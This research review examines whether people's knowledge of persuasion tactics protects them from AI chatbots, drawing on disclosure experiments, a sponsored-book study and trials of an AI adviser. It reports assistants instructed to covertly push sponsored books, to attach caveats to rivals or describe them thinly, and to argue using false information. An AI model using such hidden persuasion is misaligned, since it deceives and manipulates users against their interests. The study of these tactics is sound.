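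A notice might also stop working once people have seen it many times. Computer users learn to click past familiar security warnings, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people could get used to their notices too, as do Smith and colleagues. DISARM has only one compulsory interruption, partly because its volunteers found the prospect of repeated warnings tiresome. Repetition could instead teach people to spot the tactics themselves, if they see enough tagged examples, but that would be a form of training, and a single session cannot test it.

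The study may have understated the benefit of disclosing intent, because participants had to complete a minimum number of exchanges to finish it. Someone at home who reads that a chatbot has been instructed to change their mind can close the window. However, a notice is reliable only if its writer is honest. A political party subject to an enforceable law might disclose its chatbot's instructions accurately, but a fraudster will not, and may well add a reassuring notice instead. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A general warning, unlike a disclosure, does not need the persuader's cooperation.

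General warnings have a different drawback. People may also apply them to chatbots that are telling the truth. Suppose that 1,000 people ask chatbots about a medical treatment. For 900 of them the chatbot is honest and accurate, and for 100 it is secretly promoting a useless product. Each kind of chatbot changes the minds of 20% of its users. A warning that halves both rates would stop 10 people from accepting the useless product and 90 from accepting good advice. If being misled is as harmful as missing good advice, the warning would do more good than harm only if it weakened the dishonest chatbot's influence more than nine times as much as the honest one's. The required ratio would be lower if being misled is worse.

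Nobody has yet shown whether warnings help people discriminate in this way. The flossing experiments showed that persuasion knowledge does not guarantee it. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI as a whole fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But a person can keep the same general opinion of AI and still discount the next accurate thing a chatbot tells her. In the DISARM experiment, general trust in AI had fallen in both groups by the end, when everyone had learned of the deception. People who had seen the notices lost more of their belief that AI assistants have users' interests at heart.

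Even truthful public campaigns face this problem, because they intend to persuade. In the UK experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties against it. People might react the same way to a health service that openly instructed a chatbot to encourage vaccination. To find out whether warnings make people more discerning or merely harder to convince, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's accuracy as well as the warning, and compare how much the warning reduces persuasion by accurate and inaccurate chatbots.

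## The view that conversational AI does not set off the skill

In the experiments with notices, researchers gave people a hint that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. Without a notice, people have to get that hint from the conversation, which may contain none of the signs they have learned to look for. If so, they don't use the persuasion knowledge they still have.

### The missing cues

One familiar sign is a visible advertisement, which people can scroll past or block with software. In a chat, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out, the model that answers a question can also choose which products to mention and how to describe them. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) uses the term "generated native advertising" for ads that a model blends into an otherwise ordinary answer, and tests how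 well software can spot them. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a chatbot looks up documents before it answers.)

A seller's obvious stake in the sale is another sign of persuasion. Ana knows that a car salesman earns commission. A chatbot doesn't need money, so someone who thinks of the program itself as the persuasion agent may see no reason for it to favor one product. To suspect a motive, they would have to think of the company that runs the chatbot and whoever may be paying that company, which a busy person is unlikely to do.

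People also recognize stock phrases, such as "only two left at this price", but a language model can write a new sentence for every customer.

The unsponsored question about flossing is a precedent for this view because it changed what students did without looking like a sales pitch. Some people expect a chat to influence them just as easily. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a small survey from April 2025 in which 31 of 48 people called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable. One respondent worried about hidden ads because "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence".

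Even with the older cues, many people struggle to pick out the ads on an ordinary search page. The argument requires only that a chat offers fewer such cues.

### What people believe about a machine's motives

People can attribute selling motives to a machine. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on robot salesclerks. Human-like robots that tried to sell came across as less sincere, and this affected customers' attitudes and behavior. So a persuader doesn't have to be human to set off the skill. But a robot salesclerk gives customers many of the usual cues because it does a salesclerk's job, and a human-like appearance may encourage them to judge it as they would a person in that job. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't work as a salesclerk or look human.

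Evidence on chatbots themselves is older. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Ischen (2022), in *Persuasive agents*, studied chatbots and voice assistants that recommended products or talked about brands. These agents were about as persuasive as interactive websites, so conversation alone did not seem to lower people's resistance. Trust mattered more, since people who trusted an agent tended to like the brand and be readier to buy, though liking the brand could equally have made them more trusting.

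Ischen also discusses a proposal that people have habits for dealing with technology that are separate from the ones they use with other people. If that is right, someone who starts a chat may use her habits from search engines and maps, which she consults for answers, instead of the ones she uses with salespeople. This would help explain why users in the DISARM experiment who were given no notice mostly trusted the intentions of a chatbot that was working against them.

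### An experiment with books

The best evidence for this view comes from the experiment that Salvi and colleagues published in April 2026. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one book from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles to receive after the study. Three-quarters of them used AI assistants at least a few times a week, so most were familiar with chatbots.

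The researchers secretly made a fifth of the books "sponsored". In the chat versions, each search of the catalog returned five books, and software picked one at random to promote. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search placement:** a search page with the sponsored books at the top and no label.
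- **Chat placement:** an AI assistant that displayed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally.
- **Active persuasion:** an assistant with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never admit it.
- **Warning and label:** an assistant that pushed just as hard, after a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, with a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- **Hidden persuasion:** an assistant with instructions to push the sponsored book without raising suspicion.

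Each assistant ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the choice of model made no reliable difference.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct picks among those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
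| Warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point gap between the two placement groups could be due to chance, which fits Ischen's comparison of chatbots with websites. People chose the sponsored book much more often only when the assistant argued for it.

The detection score combines two questions that participants answered after choosing. The first asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of every book the assistant had recommended and marked the ones it seemed to favor. Their score is the share of marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked four books, three of them sponsored, scored 75%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. A group's score is the average across all its members,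 which is roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by the share of correct picks. For active persuasion, 22.3% × 80.1% gives 17.9%.

The score is low because more than three-quarters of the active persuasion group reported no bias, even though the assistant had instructions to be blatant. Those who did report bias were usually right about which books the assistant favored.

Even 22.3% may overstate how often people noticed the persuasion, because about 11% of people in the placement groups also reported bias, mostly without being able to identify the sponsored books. Active persuasion raised the share by only about 12 points. When the assistant hid its intent, the share was not reliably higher than in the placement groups.

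However, the word "bias" implies disapproval, so the question mixes noticing with judging, two of the steps described earlier. In the group with labels, 60% said they had noticed no bias, although they had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" beside the promoted books. Some of them probably knew that the assistant was promoting books but didn't consider that biased. Some people in the unlabeled groups may likewise have noticed the assistant's enthusiasm and seen nothing wrong with it.

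The experiment also did not compare the assistant with a human bookseller or a written sales pitch. It shows that most people reported no bias when an AI promoted a book, but not that more would have reported it if a person had done so. That comparison matters because people in the placement groups missed unlabeled promotion on the search page almost as often as people did in the chat.

### Tactics that advertising does not teach

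Salvi and colleagues also looked at how the assistants persuaded. They listed eleven tactics, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less attractive. Three AI models labeled the book descriptions for these tactics in all 1,207 conversations from the three persuasion groups. A tactic counted only if all three models found it.

When actively persuading, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others, and tied them to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. They attached caveats to the other books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. They rarely made outright false claims in a sponsored book's favor.

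For example, a reader might ask an assistant for a novel set in the Second World War. The assistant writes a warm paragraph about a sponsored novel and connects it to a book she said she loved. It describes a second novel as "well researched, though some readers find the first half slow" and a third as "a family story set in occupied France". Even if every sentence is true, the descriptions leave her wanting the sponsored novel.

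The assistant's treatment of rival books predicted its success better than its praise did. With the other tactics held constant, readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for thin descriptions of rivals and 11.8 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise had no detectable association with success, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained it.

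These are correlations, because the assistants chose their own tactics. An assistant may have written more caveats for readers who were easy to steer anyway. The human coders also agreed least on thin descriptions. When the researchers added measures of writing style, such as length and confidence, the figures for caveats and thin descriptions fell to 14.2 and 17.0 points, and neither differed clearly from chance. These measures overlap with the tactics, since a thin description is mostly a short one, and sponsored books got about 67 more words than their rivals.

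Advertising gives people little practice in spotting either tactic. An advertisement nearly always praises its own product, so people learn to discount praise. Some advertisements attack a competitor, but they show which company is behind the attack. In a chat, a caveat looks like candor, so a shopper who has learned that sellers exaggerate may trust an assistant more for admitting that one book starts slowly, without noticing that it has not criticized the book it recommends.

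A thin description is even harder to notice, because the shopper would have to know what else the assistant could have written. The people who judged a restaurant more harshly for a missing inspection grade knew that such grades exist, but nobody expects a particular number of sentences about a novel. The shopper also has little chance to learn from the experience, because nobody tells her afterwards which book was sponsored.

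Some people know these tactics from elsewhere. An estate agent may show a couple two dismal flats before the one he wants to let, and the couple may work out that he did it to make the third look better. The same lesson would apply in the bookshop if they remembered it. But they learned it from an estate agent, and the assistant has given them no reason to think of him.

Hiding the intent made persuasion less effective. Sponsored choices were still about 21 points above chance, roughly half the 41-point rise under open pushing. The assistants in the hidden group had instructions to keep their descriptions at similar lengths. The difference in thin descriptions of rivals fell from 42 points to 8, and the difference in caveats fell from 55 to 38. Differences in tactics and style account for most of the lost effect, so the assistants' restraint seems to have caused it, rather than customers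 being more alert. A sponsor who wants to stay unnoticed therefore loses some sales but can keep many of them.

### Why warnings worked in political chats

One objection is that warnings roughly halved persuasion in the political chats. But if people resist once they know what a chatbot is doing, a warning and a label on every promoted book should have reduced sponsored choices too. Salvi and colleagues found that these choices went from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference they could not distinguish from chance.

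The notices may still have had an effect. The 95% range for the difference runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of five or six points.

The comparison also combines two separate studies. The group without labels took part between 19 and 26 January 2026, and the group with labels between 9 and 11 February. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences between them could have hidden part of the labels' effect or created part of the apparent one. The same applies to the comparison between open and hidden persuasion, though that gap, at 20.5 points, is harder to explain this way.

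Even so, the notices probably did less here than in the political chats. Active persuasion raised sponsored choices 41 points above chance, so halving that effect would lower them by about 20 points, which is outside the range. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the difference.

| | Policy chats in the UK | Political chats in the US | Book shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
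| What the notice disclosed | This chatbot's instructions to change the person's opinion, its position and its orders to hide its aim | Language models can mislead, select evidence and follow instructions to manipulate | The chatbot will promote some products, with a "Sponsored" label on each |
| What people had to defend | An opinion about the policy | An opinion the chatbot usually argued against | Often no opinion of these particular books |
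| Outcome | Movement on a 100-point scale | Movement on a 100-point scale | One choice |
| Effect | About half the movement | 48% less movement | 5.7 points fewer sponsored choices, possibly chance |

The bookshop warning was vaguer about method than either political notice. "Promote" could mean just putting a book at the top of a list, as shops and search engines do. A shopper who reads "Sponsored" beside one book learns something about that book, but the most effective persuasion may have been in the descriptions of the other four, unlabeled books. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the assistant's advice.

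Participants' later decisions offer some support for this view. They could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead, and they could change their minds after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books. In the group with labels, the share keeping the book then fell by 5.0 points, almost as much as in the groups without labels. The explanation apparently told people something new even if they had already read the warning. However, it also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have led some people to change their minds.

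Participants choosing among five unfamiliar novels had less reason to resist persuasion than someone whose support for a policy is challenged by a chatbot, because they had no position to defend and no arguments of their own to answer with. The sponsored book was also as likely to suit them as any other, so they lost nothing by picking it. Some may have noticed the promotion and reasonably taken the recommendation anyway. In the labeled group, the assistants occasionally even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

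Few people cared much about the choice, either. Only about 36% kept their book when offered a dollar instead, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. Indifference also made warnings useless in the older studies, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the UK disclosure worked on policies people cared about only moderately.

The outcomes also differ, which could make the same resistance look larger or smaller. Suppose a reader would rate all five books at 60 out of 100. The assistant's descriptions raise the sponsored book to 70 and lower the others to 50. A warning that halves the effect brings these ratings to 65 and 55, but she still chooses the sponsored book, so the warning's effect would show up in her ratings and not in a count of choices.

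The formula for the share persuaded suggests how both results could be true. In the group that saw labels, the share of people who reported bias was 17.6 percentage points higher, and the share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower. If the labels worked only by making more people recognize the bias, then recognizing it made a person about 32 points less likely to choose a sponsored book (5.7 ÷ 17.6 = 0.32). About 68% of the people who didn't recognize the bias would then have chosen one, compared with 36% of those who did. The 5.7-point estimate is far too uncertain for these figures to be trusted, but they show that a small overall drop is compatible with a skill that works well in the few people who use it.

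On this reading, the bookshop and the political chats support much the same conclusion. People resist when they understand that the advice is a sales pitch, and a "Sponsored" label often doesn't make that clear. A direct test would randomly assign bookshop customers to see either the ordinary label or a fuller disclosure of intent, for example that the assistant has instructions to praise one book and talk down the other four.

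### Advertising in commercial chatbots

Ads are now common in chatbots, though officially they are milder than what the assistants in the experiment did. In January, OpenAI published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which requires that ads not influence ChatGPT's answers and that they be separate and clearly labeled. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing ads in February to American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the ads a person has responded to before. At launch it excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

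The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of ChatGPT advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

Google is moving in the same direction. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, to ten more countries. In the US, sponsored results can now also appear when a user asks a follow-up question. Google has promised clear labels. In December, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on a Google DeepMind job advertisement that points to plans for ads in the Gemini chatbot based on users' conversations.

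A labeled ad below an answer brings back the most familiar cue. It resembles the chat placement in the experiment, with a label added, and placement alone swayed few people. But the ad may also fit the conversation closely. Before choosing an ad, OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a person wants from several turns of conversation, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. If someone has spent ten minutes describing the tent they want, an ad for that tent may feel like part of the help.

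Since September, OpenAI has also been testing Sponsored Agents, an ad format that users can talk with. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). The conversation is labeled and separate from the original chat. The user can explain what she needs, ask questions and follow a link to the company's website. The agent could adapt its persuasion to each user, but its commercial interest is obvious, so Ana could treat it much as she treats a car salesman. It is not yet known whether people do so inside an app they normally use for advice.

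The 61.2% figure applies to a different arrangement, in which the assistant giving the advice is also instructed to sell. OpenAI's rules forbid this in ChatGPT's own answers, but they don't bind other companies. Amazon and Walmart, for example, have shopping assistants, and a retailer may earn more from some products than from others. A customer would have trouble telling from the conversation alone whether an assistant had such instructions. In the experiment, 85% of the people whose assistant hid its intent reported no bias.

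## The view that recognizing tactics protects little even against people

Many of the people who missed the assistant's bias might have chosen the same book if they had spotted it. The two views described so far differ on whether people recognize persuasion in a chat, but both depend on the assumption that recognizing it helps. Research on advertising, most of it older than today's chatbots, casts doubt on this. People who can explain why a film star appears in a perfume advertisement still buy the perfume. If such knowledge never protected people much against advertisers and salespeople, they have little protection to carry over to AI.

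People who notice an attempt would then give in nearly as often as people who don't, so r would be close to u in the formula for the share persuaded.

### A lesson about fake experts

In 2002 Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues published *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, which describes three experiments on teaching students to resist one advertising tactic. Advertisers often show someone who looks like an expert, because people tend to trust experts. The students learned the rule that this person must be a real authority, not a model dressed as one, and must be an expert on the product. By this rule, a heart surgeon may recommend a blood-pressure monitor but not a car, and an actor dressed as a surgeon may recommend neither. The students then practised on real advertisements, some of which broke the rule.

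In the first experiment, students who had taken the lesson found advertisements with false authorities less persuasive than other students did. They also found advertisements with genuine authorities more persuasive, so the lesson had not made them distrust all the advertisements. In the second experiment, the lesson's effect carried over to new advertisements, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

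Sagarin and colleagues suspected that the students were still held back because they accepted that fake experts fool people but didn't believe they could be fooled themselves. The third experiment therefore compared two ways of teaching the same rule. One group read that people like them were vulnerable to the tactic. The other group first looked at an advertisement featuring a "stockbroker" and wrote down how convincing they found it. They then looked back at their answers and read that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled, because the stockbroker was a fake.

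Students who had noticed that the stockbroker fooled them became clearly more resistant to other false authorities. Those who had only read that they were vulnerable were little more resistant than students who had never learned the rule. The first two groups both knew how to spot a fake expert, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap between them.

Sagarin and colleagues' explanation is an illusion of invulnerability, the belief that persuasion works on other people but not on oneself. Someone who believes this treats a lesson about tactics as information about gullible people. Everyday experience does little to correct the belief, because people who have been persuaded usually feel that they are following their own preferences. A customer may know that salesmen look for common ground and still think that the one she bought from was simply nice.

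These experiments only partly support the sceptical view. The third suggests that a person can know a rule, accept it and get almost no protection from it. But the first two found some benefit without any special demonstration, and the demonstration took only a few minutes. A sceptic can reply that people seldom get such a demonstration in everyday life, because advertisers don't tell customers which purchases their advertising caused. The students were also judging advertisements in a study, which is different from turning down a product in a shop.

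### Children who understand advertisements

Parents, teachers and regulators have long hoped that children who understand advertising will be less affected by it. If this is true, advertising should affect children less as they get older, since a fifteen-year-old understands it far better than a six-year-old does.

In their 2006 review of research on food advertising, *Does Advertising Literacy Mediate the Effects of Advertising on Children?*, Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper found no good evidence that young children are more affected than teenagers. They suggest that young children respond mostly to characters, music and bright colours, while teenagers can follow an advertisement's arguments and so be persuaded by them. Understanding may therefore change which advertisements work on a child without making advertising as a whole less effective.

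Comparing age groups doesn't isolate the effect of understanding advertising, though, because teenagers differ from small children in many other ways. They have more money and choose more of their own food, which could hide a benefit of knowing more.

Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009) more directly tested the traditional theory's assumption that advertising has less influence on children who know more about it. They surveyed children aged eight to twelve to see whether those who watched more television advertising wanted more of the advertised products. This link was weaker among children who understood that advertisers want to persuade, but only among the older ones. Even that result is a correlation, and children who understand advertisers' motives may differ from their classmates in other ways.

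Two years later, in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011), Rozendaal and colleagues set out why the filter so often fails. Modern advertising works largely on feelings. A child watching a funny advertisement for sweets isn't weighing a claim, so nothing prompts her to use what she knows about advertising. To use it anyway, she would have to interrupt her enjoyment, remember that the advertisement was made to sell sweets, and resist wanting them while she thinks about that. Children are still developing the self-control this takes.

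Hoek (2020) examined one part of this account in 48 children aged ten to thirteen. The study tested whether thinking of what they know about advertising protects children only if they also have good inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Hoek concluded that inhibitory control is important for resisting advertising. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence that inhibitory control matters than of how much it matters.

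Rozendaal and her colleagues therefore wanted researchers to measure whether children actually use their knowledge while watching, as well as what they know. They also wanted to know whether children have attitudes that protect them without much thought, such as a general dislike of advertisements.

That kind of defence takes little effort but is crude. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how people who have caught one advertiser misleading them may come to treat all advertising as untruthful. They are then harder to fool, but also more likely to reject true claims.

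Part of this explanation doesn't apply to adults, because they have more self-control than children. But an adult who is busy or enjoying herself may have as little attention to spare for an advertiser's motives as a child does. The students who counted their eye blinks were adults, and they lost nearly all of their resistance to a suspect sponsor.

### What the averages measure

A sceptic also has to explain the many experiments in which persuasion knowledge did make a difference. Eisend and Tarrahi's meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), statistically combined the results of studies from more than 25 years. Most results showed that persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively and think less well of what marketers do, though the findings varied considerably from study to study.

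This is compatible with the sceptical view, though it seems to contradict it. Thinking less of a marketer is part of the step called judging, and a person can take that step without taking the next one. A customer may find a shop's "last chance" emails irritating and manipulative and still buy the coat on the last day.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on notices such as "This program contains product placement". The notices made people more likely to recognize the content as advertising and understand its purpose. They also made people more resistant to persuasion and worsened their opinions of the brand and the source.

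"Resistance" in that list covers scepticism, critical thinking and the feeling of having been deceived. None of the eleven outcomes in the analysis measures what people bought. The closest is their stated intention to act, such as by buying the product or contacting the advertiser, and Eisend and colleagues don't include this among the main effects they report.

They also tested how the notices work by separating recognizing that something is an advertisement from understanding that it is there to sell a product or change an opinion. Researchers often lump the two together as persuasion knowledge. People who recognized the advertising remembered the brand better, but recognition alone did not change their opinion of it. Understanding the intent did change their opinion, but had no effect on memory.

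A notice that only helps people recognize an ad may even benefit the advertiser, since people remember the brand and think no worse of it. This may partly explain why "Sponsored" labels had so little effect in the bookshop. But the result also suggests that understanding an ad's purpose has some effect of its own, which a complete sceptic would not expect. The experimenters usually randomized who saw a notice but not who understood the ad's purpose, though, so people who were already critical of a brand may also have been quicker to see what it was trying to do.

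Laboratory methods may have further inflated the averages. In *Priming Skepticism*, which reports three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, Isaac and Grayson compared the usual reminders of marketers' bad motives with a balanced version that also mentioned good ones. The two versions could produce different amounts of scepticism. Some of the wariness researchers have credited to persuasion knowledge may therefore come from being reminded of marketers' bad motives.

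### When recognizing a tactic raises trust

Persuasion knowledge can even help the persuader, for example when a shopper takes heavy promotion as a sign of quality. Earlier researchers had mostly studied tactics that people regard as underhand, but in *Beyond Skepticism* (2017), Isaac and Grayson studied tactics that people find credible. When people drew on persuasion knowledge in response to credible tactics, they thought better of both the product and the persuader.

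Correctly recognizing a tactic can make it work better. For example, a shop might offer a money-back guarantee on its kettles. A shopper who doesn't think about the guarantee may hardly notice it. One who asks herself why the shop offers it will see that it is meant to make her buy. But she may also reason that a shop selling bad kettles would lose money on refunds, and so become more willing to buy.

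In an interview with Madhusoodanan in *how to make ads that even savvy customers trust*, Grayson therefore warns advertisers that they may become too careful if they expect customers to be suspicious of everything they do. He suggests that they look for what customers find informative and helpful.

This finding weakens the idea that knowing about tactics protects people from them, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is useless. The shopper with the kettle probably made a better decision than she would have made without thinking. She coped well in Friestad and Wright's terms, but she would count as a failure in an experiment that measures only how many people refuse.

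Recognizing a credible tactic can mislead people when a dishonest persuader copies it. A guarantee from a company that will soon disappear looks the same as any other. A shopper's reasoning about why honest shops offer guarantees then leads her to trust a fraud, and the better she understands guarantees, the more convincing she may find the false one.

### The reply from the exceptions

Defenders of persuasion knowledge can accept that its average effects are small and still argue that it protects people well when they think of it at the right moment, want to use it, and have a way to respond.

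Some evidence supports each of these conditions. Busy customers judged a salesperson more warily after a reminder of persuasion motives. Sagarin's students used their rule once the stockbroker had embarrassed them, and warnings in the older experiments worked mainly on people who cared about the topic. People also need something they can do about the tactic. A tenant who hears that another couple is coming to see the flat at five may know that agents say this to everyone, but she will sign anyway if she has nowhere else to live. If she had two more viewings that afternoon, she could leave.

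A calculation with invented numbers shows how an average can hide such cases. Suppose 1,000 people have learned about a tactic. Half remember what they learned when they encounter the tactic, half of those believe it could work on them, and half of those have a way to respond. That leaves 125 people. If the knowledge makes each of them 40 percentage points less likely to give in and does nothing for the other 875, the average drop is 0.125 × 40, or 5 points. A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a drop that small.

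Because the shares multiply, raising only one of them has a limited effect. If everybody thought of the tactic in time and nothing else changed, the drop would double to 10 points. Raising all three shares from 50% to 80% would increase the drop to about 20 points.

The meta-analysis of sponsorship notices fits this account, since the effects depended on what the notice said, when it appeared, whether people were aware of it, the product, and the people in the sample. But if a defender explains every failure by a missing condition, the claim is hard to disprove. The reply would be stronger if researchers could predict when the knowledge will work. Isaac and Calder suggest that a theory of this kind could borrow from accounts that distinguish quick, effortless judgment from slow deliberation.

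The sceptic and the defender can both accept that the average gain is 5 points and that a few people gain a great deal. They disagree about whether the right conditions are common outside experiments, or can be made common. In most of the successful cases, a researcher supplied the reminder or the motivation.

### People who notice and comply anyway

The sceptical view predicts that many people will recognize what a chatbot is doing and still go along with it. Notices should raise people's scores on persuasion knowledge and lower their opinion of the chatbot, but have much less effect on what they believe or choose.

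*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to signals from people's bodies. The researchers disclosed this halfway through the session. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but it was less clear whether the disclosure changed how far their attitudes moved. Someone who calls a chatbot unconvincing while it keeps changing her mind would be an example of the illusion of invulnerability.

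The experiment can't establish that this happened. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so people may have given lower ratings because they were tired of the task. The researchers also did not measure persuasion knowledge. The British participants who saw no notice may be another case, since many seem to have sensed the persuasion and still changed their opinions.

The same British experiment also provides the main evidence against this view. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the intent disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by almost a point out of 7 among people who remembered it, and this time persuasion fell too. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand used also cut persuasion by about half. Both results suggest that recognizing persuasion gives people some protection.

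In both experiments, the researchers alerted participants to the persuasion. A sceptic can therefore still hold the narrower view that people get little protection from what they notice for themselves, especially when they are choosing a product and have no opinion to defend.

Researchers could test this by adapting Sagarin's third experiment. They could have an AI assistant talk shoppers into choosing a sponsored book, then show them how it had done so. A randomly chosen comparison group would use an assistant that treated all books alike. Some weeks later, everyone would spend their own money in a seemingly unrelated shop, where another assistant would push certain products without any warning to the shoppers. If the shoppers who had been fooled noticed the pushing more often than the comparison group and bought far fewer of those products, the narrower version would be wrong. If they noticed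 it more often but bought just as many, the sceptic would be right.

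## Whether people learn to resist AI from experience or training

Consumers learn a good deal about persuasion from mistakes they notice themselves. A shopper whose new kettle leaks remembers who recommended it and is harder to sell to next time. But people often don't notice when a chatbot has given them bad advice. Someone who bought a sponsored novel on an assistant's advice may never find out that it was sponsored. Using AI may therefore not teach people to resist it, and several groups of researchers have tried training them instead.

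### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust an AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. People got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those again.

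In most cases the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. It established a track record in its first four conversations with each participant, arguing for the right answer always, half the time, or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer. Participants knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" that might sometimes be wrong.

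The first three experiments, all with students, tested whether people need to see the correct answers to learn from this record. The table shows how many people switched in the fifth conversation.

| | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: correct answer shown each time, unsure of the fifth question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure of the fifth question | 90% | 88% | 89% |
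| Experiment 3: correct answer shown each time, sure of the fifth question | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, sure of the fifth question | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Experiment 3 is the best evidence because it assigned feedback at random, while the first two experiments took place at different times. It was also the hardest test for the adviser, because participants had answered the fifth question correctly and with about 95% confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. With feedback, 67% switched if the adviser had been right so far and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, there was no sign that people had learned anything. The adviser persuaded 38% if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

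Even feedback protected people only partly. In Experiment 1, participants saw the adviser get four questions in a row wrong, yet 61% of those who then disagreed with it still switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers.

Feedback can also help an adviser that starts out honest and later deceives. In Experiment 3, the adviser with the perfect record was wrong about the fifth question. It persuaded 67% of the people who had seen proof of its record and 38% of those who had not. A swindler who pays out small profits before asking for a large sum relies on the same kind of learning.

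Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a line claiming which answer was correct. Far fewer of them switched, but with feedback they also learned to tell a good source from a bad one (25% against 6%). People may therefore have learned how reliable the AI was from feedback, without needing a conversation.

### Trust that starts high

People trusted the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin wary and rely on it once it had proved itself. In Experiment 4, the adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, when it had no track record. In Experiment 1, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, after feedback had shown them its earlier errors. When people received no feedback, its success rate showed no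 steady change.

The researchers conclude that people lose trust in an AI more than they gain it. This fits the results for questions people were unsure about, where an adviser that already persuades nine people in ten can gain little more trust. But on questions people were sure about, a proven record did add trust (67% versus 38%).

One reason for the high starting point is that people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know, so they have trouble catching mistakes. In the first conversations of Experiment 2, though, the adviser persuaded 88% of the participants who disagreed with it when it was right and 54% when it was wrong, so they evidently sensed that some of its arguments were weak. When they did, they kept their own answer to that question but trusted the adviser as much as before on the next one.

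Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to stick to their answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This was sensible, because participants were wrong 45% of the time when they said they were at least 90% confident. People with that error rate who disagree with an adviser can't tell who is wrong until they see the correct answer.

Experiment 4 also compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants the researchers had given an answer to argue for. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser and participant already agreed, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% to 50%. Only the AI was clearly more persuasive when it had a good record. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it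 had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for the humans.

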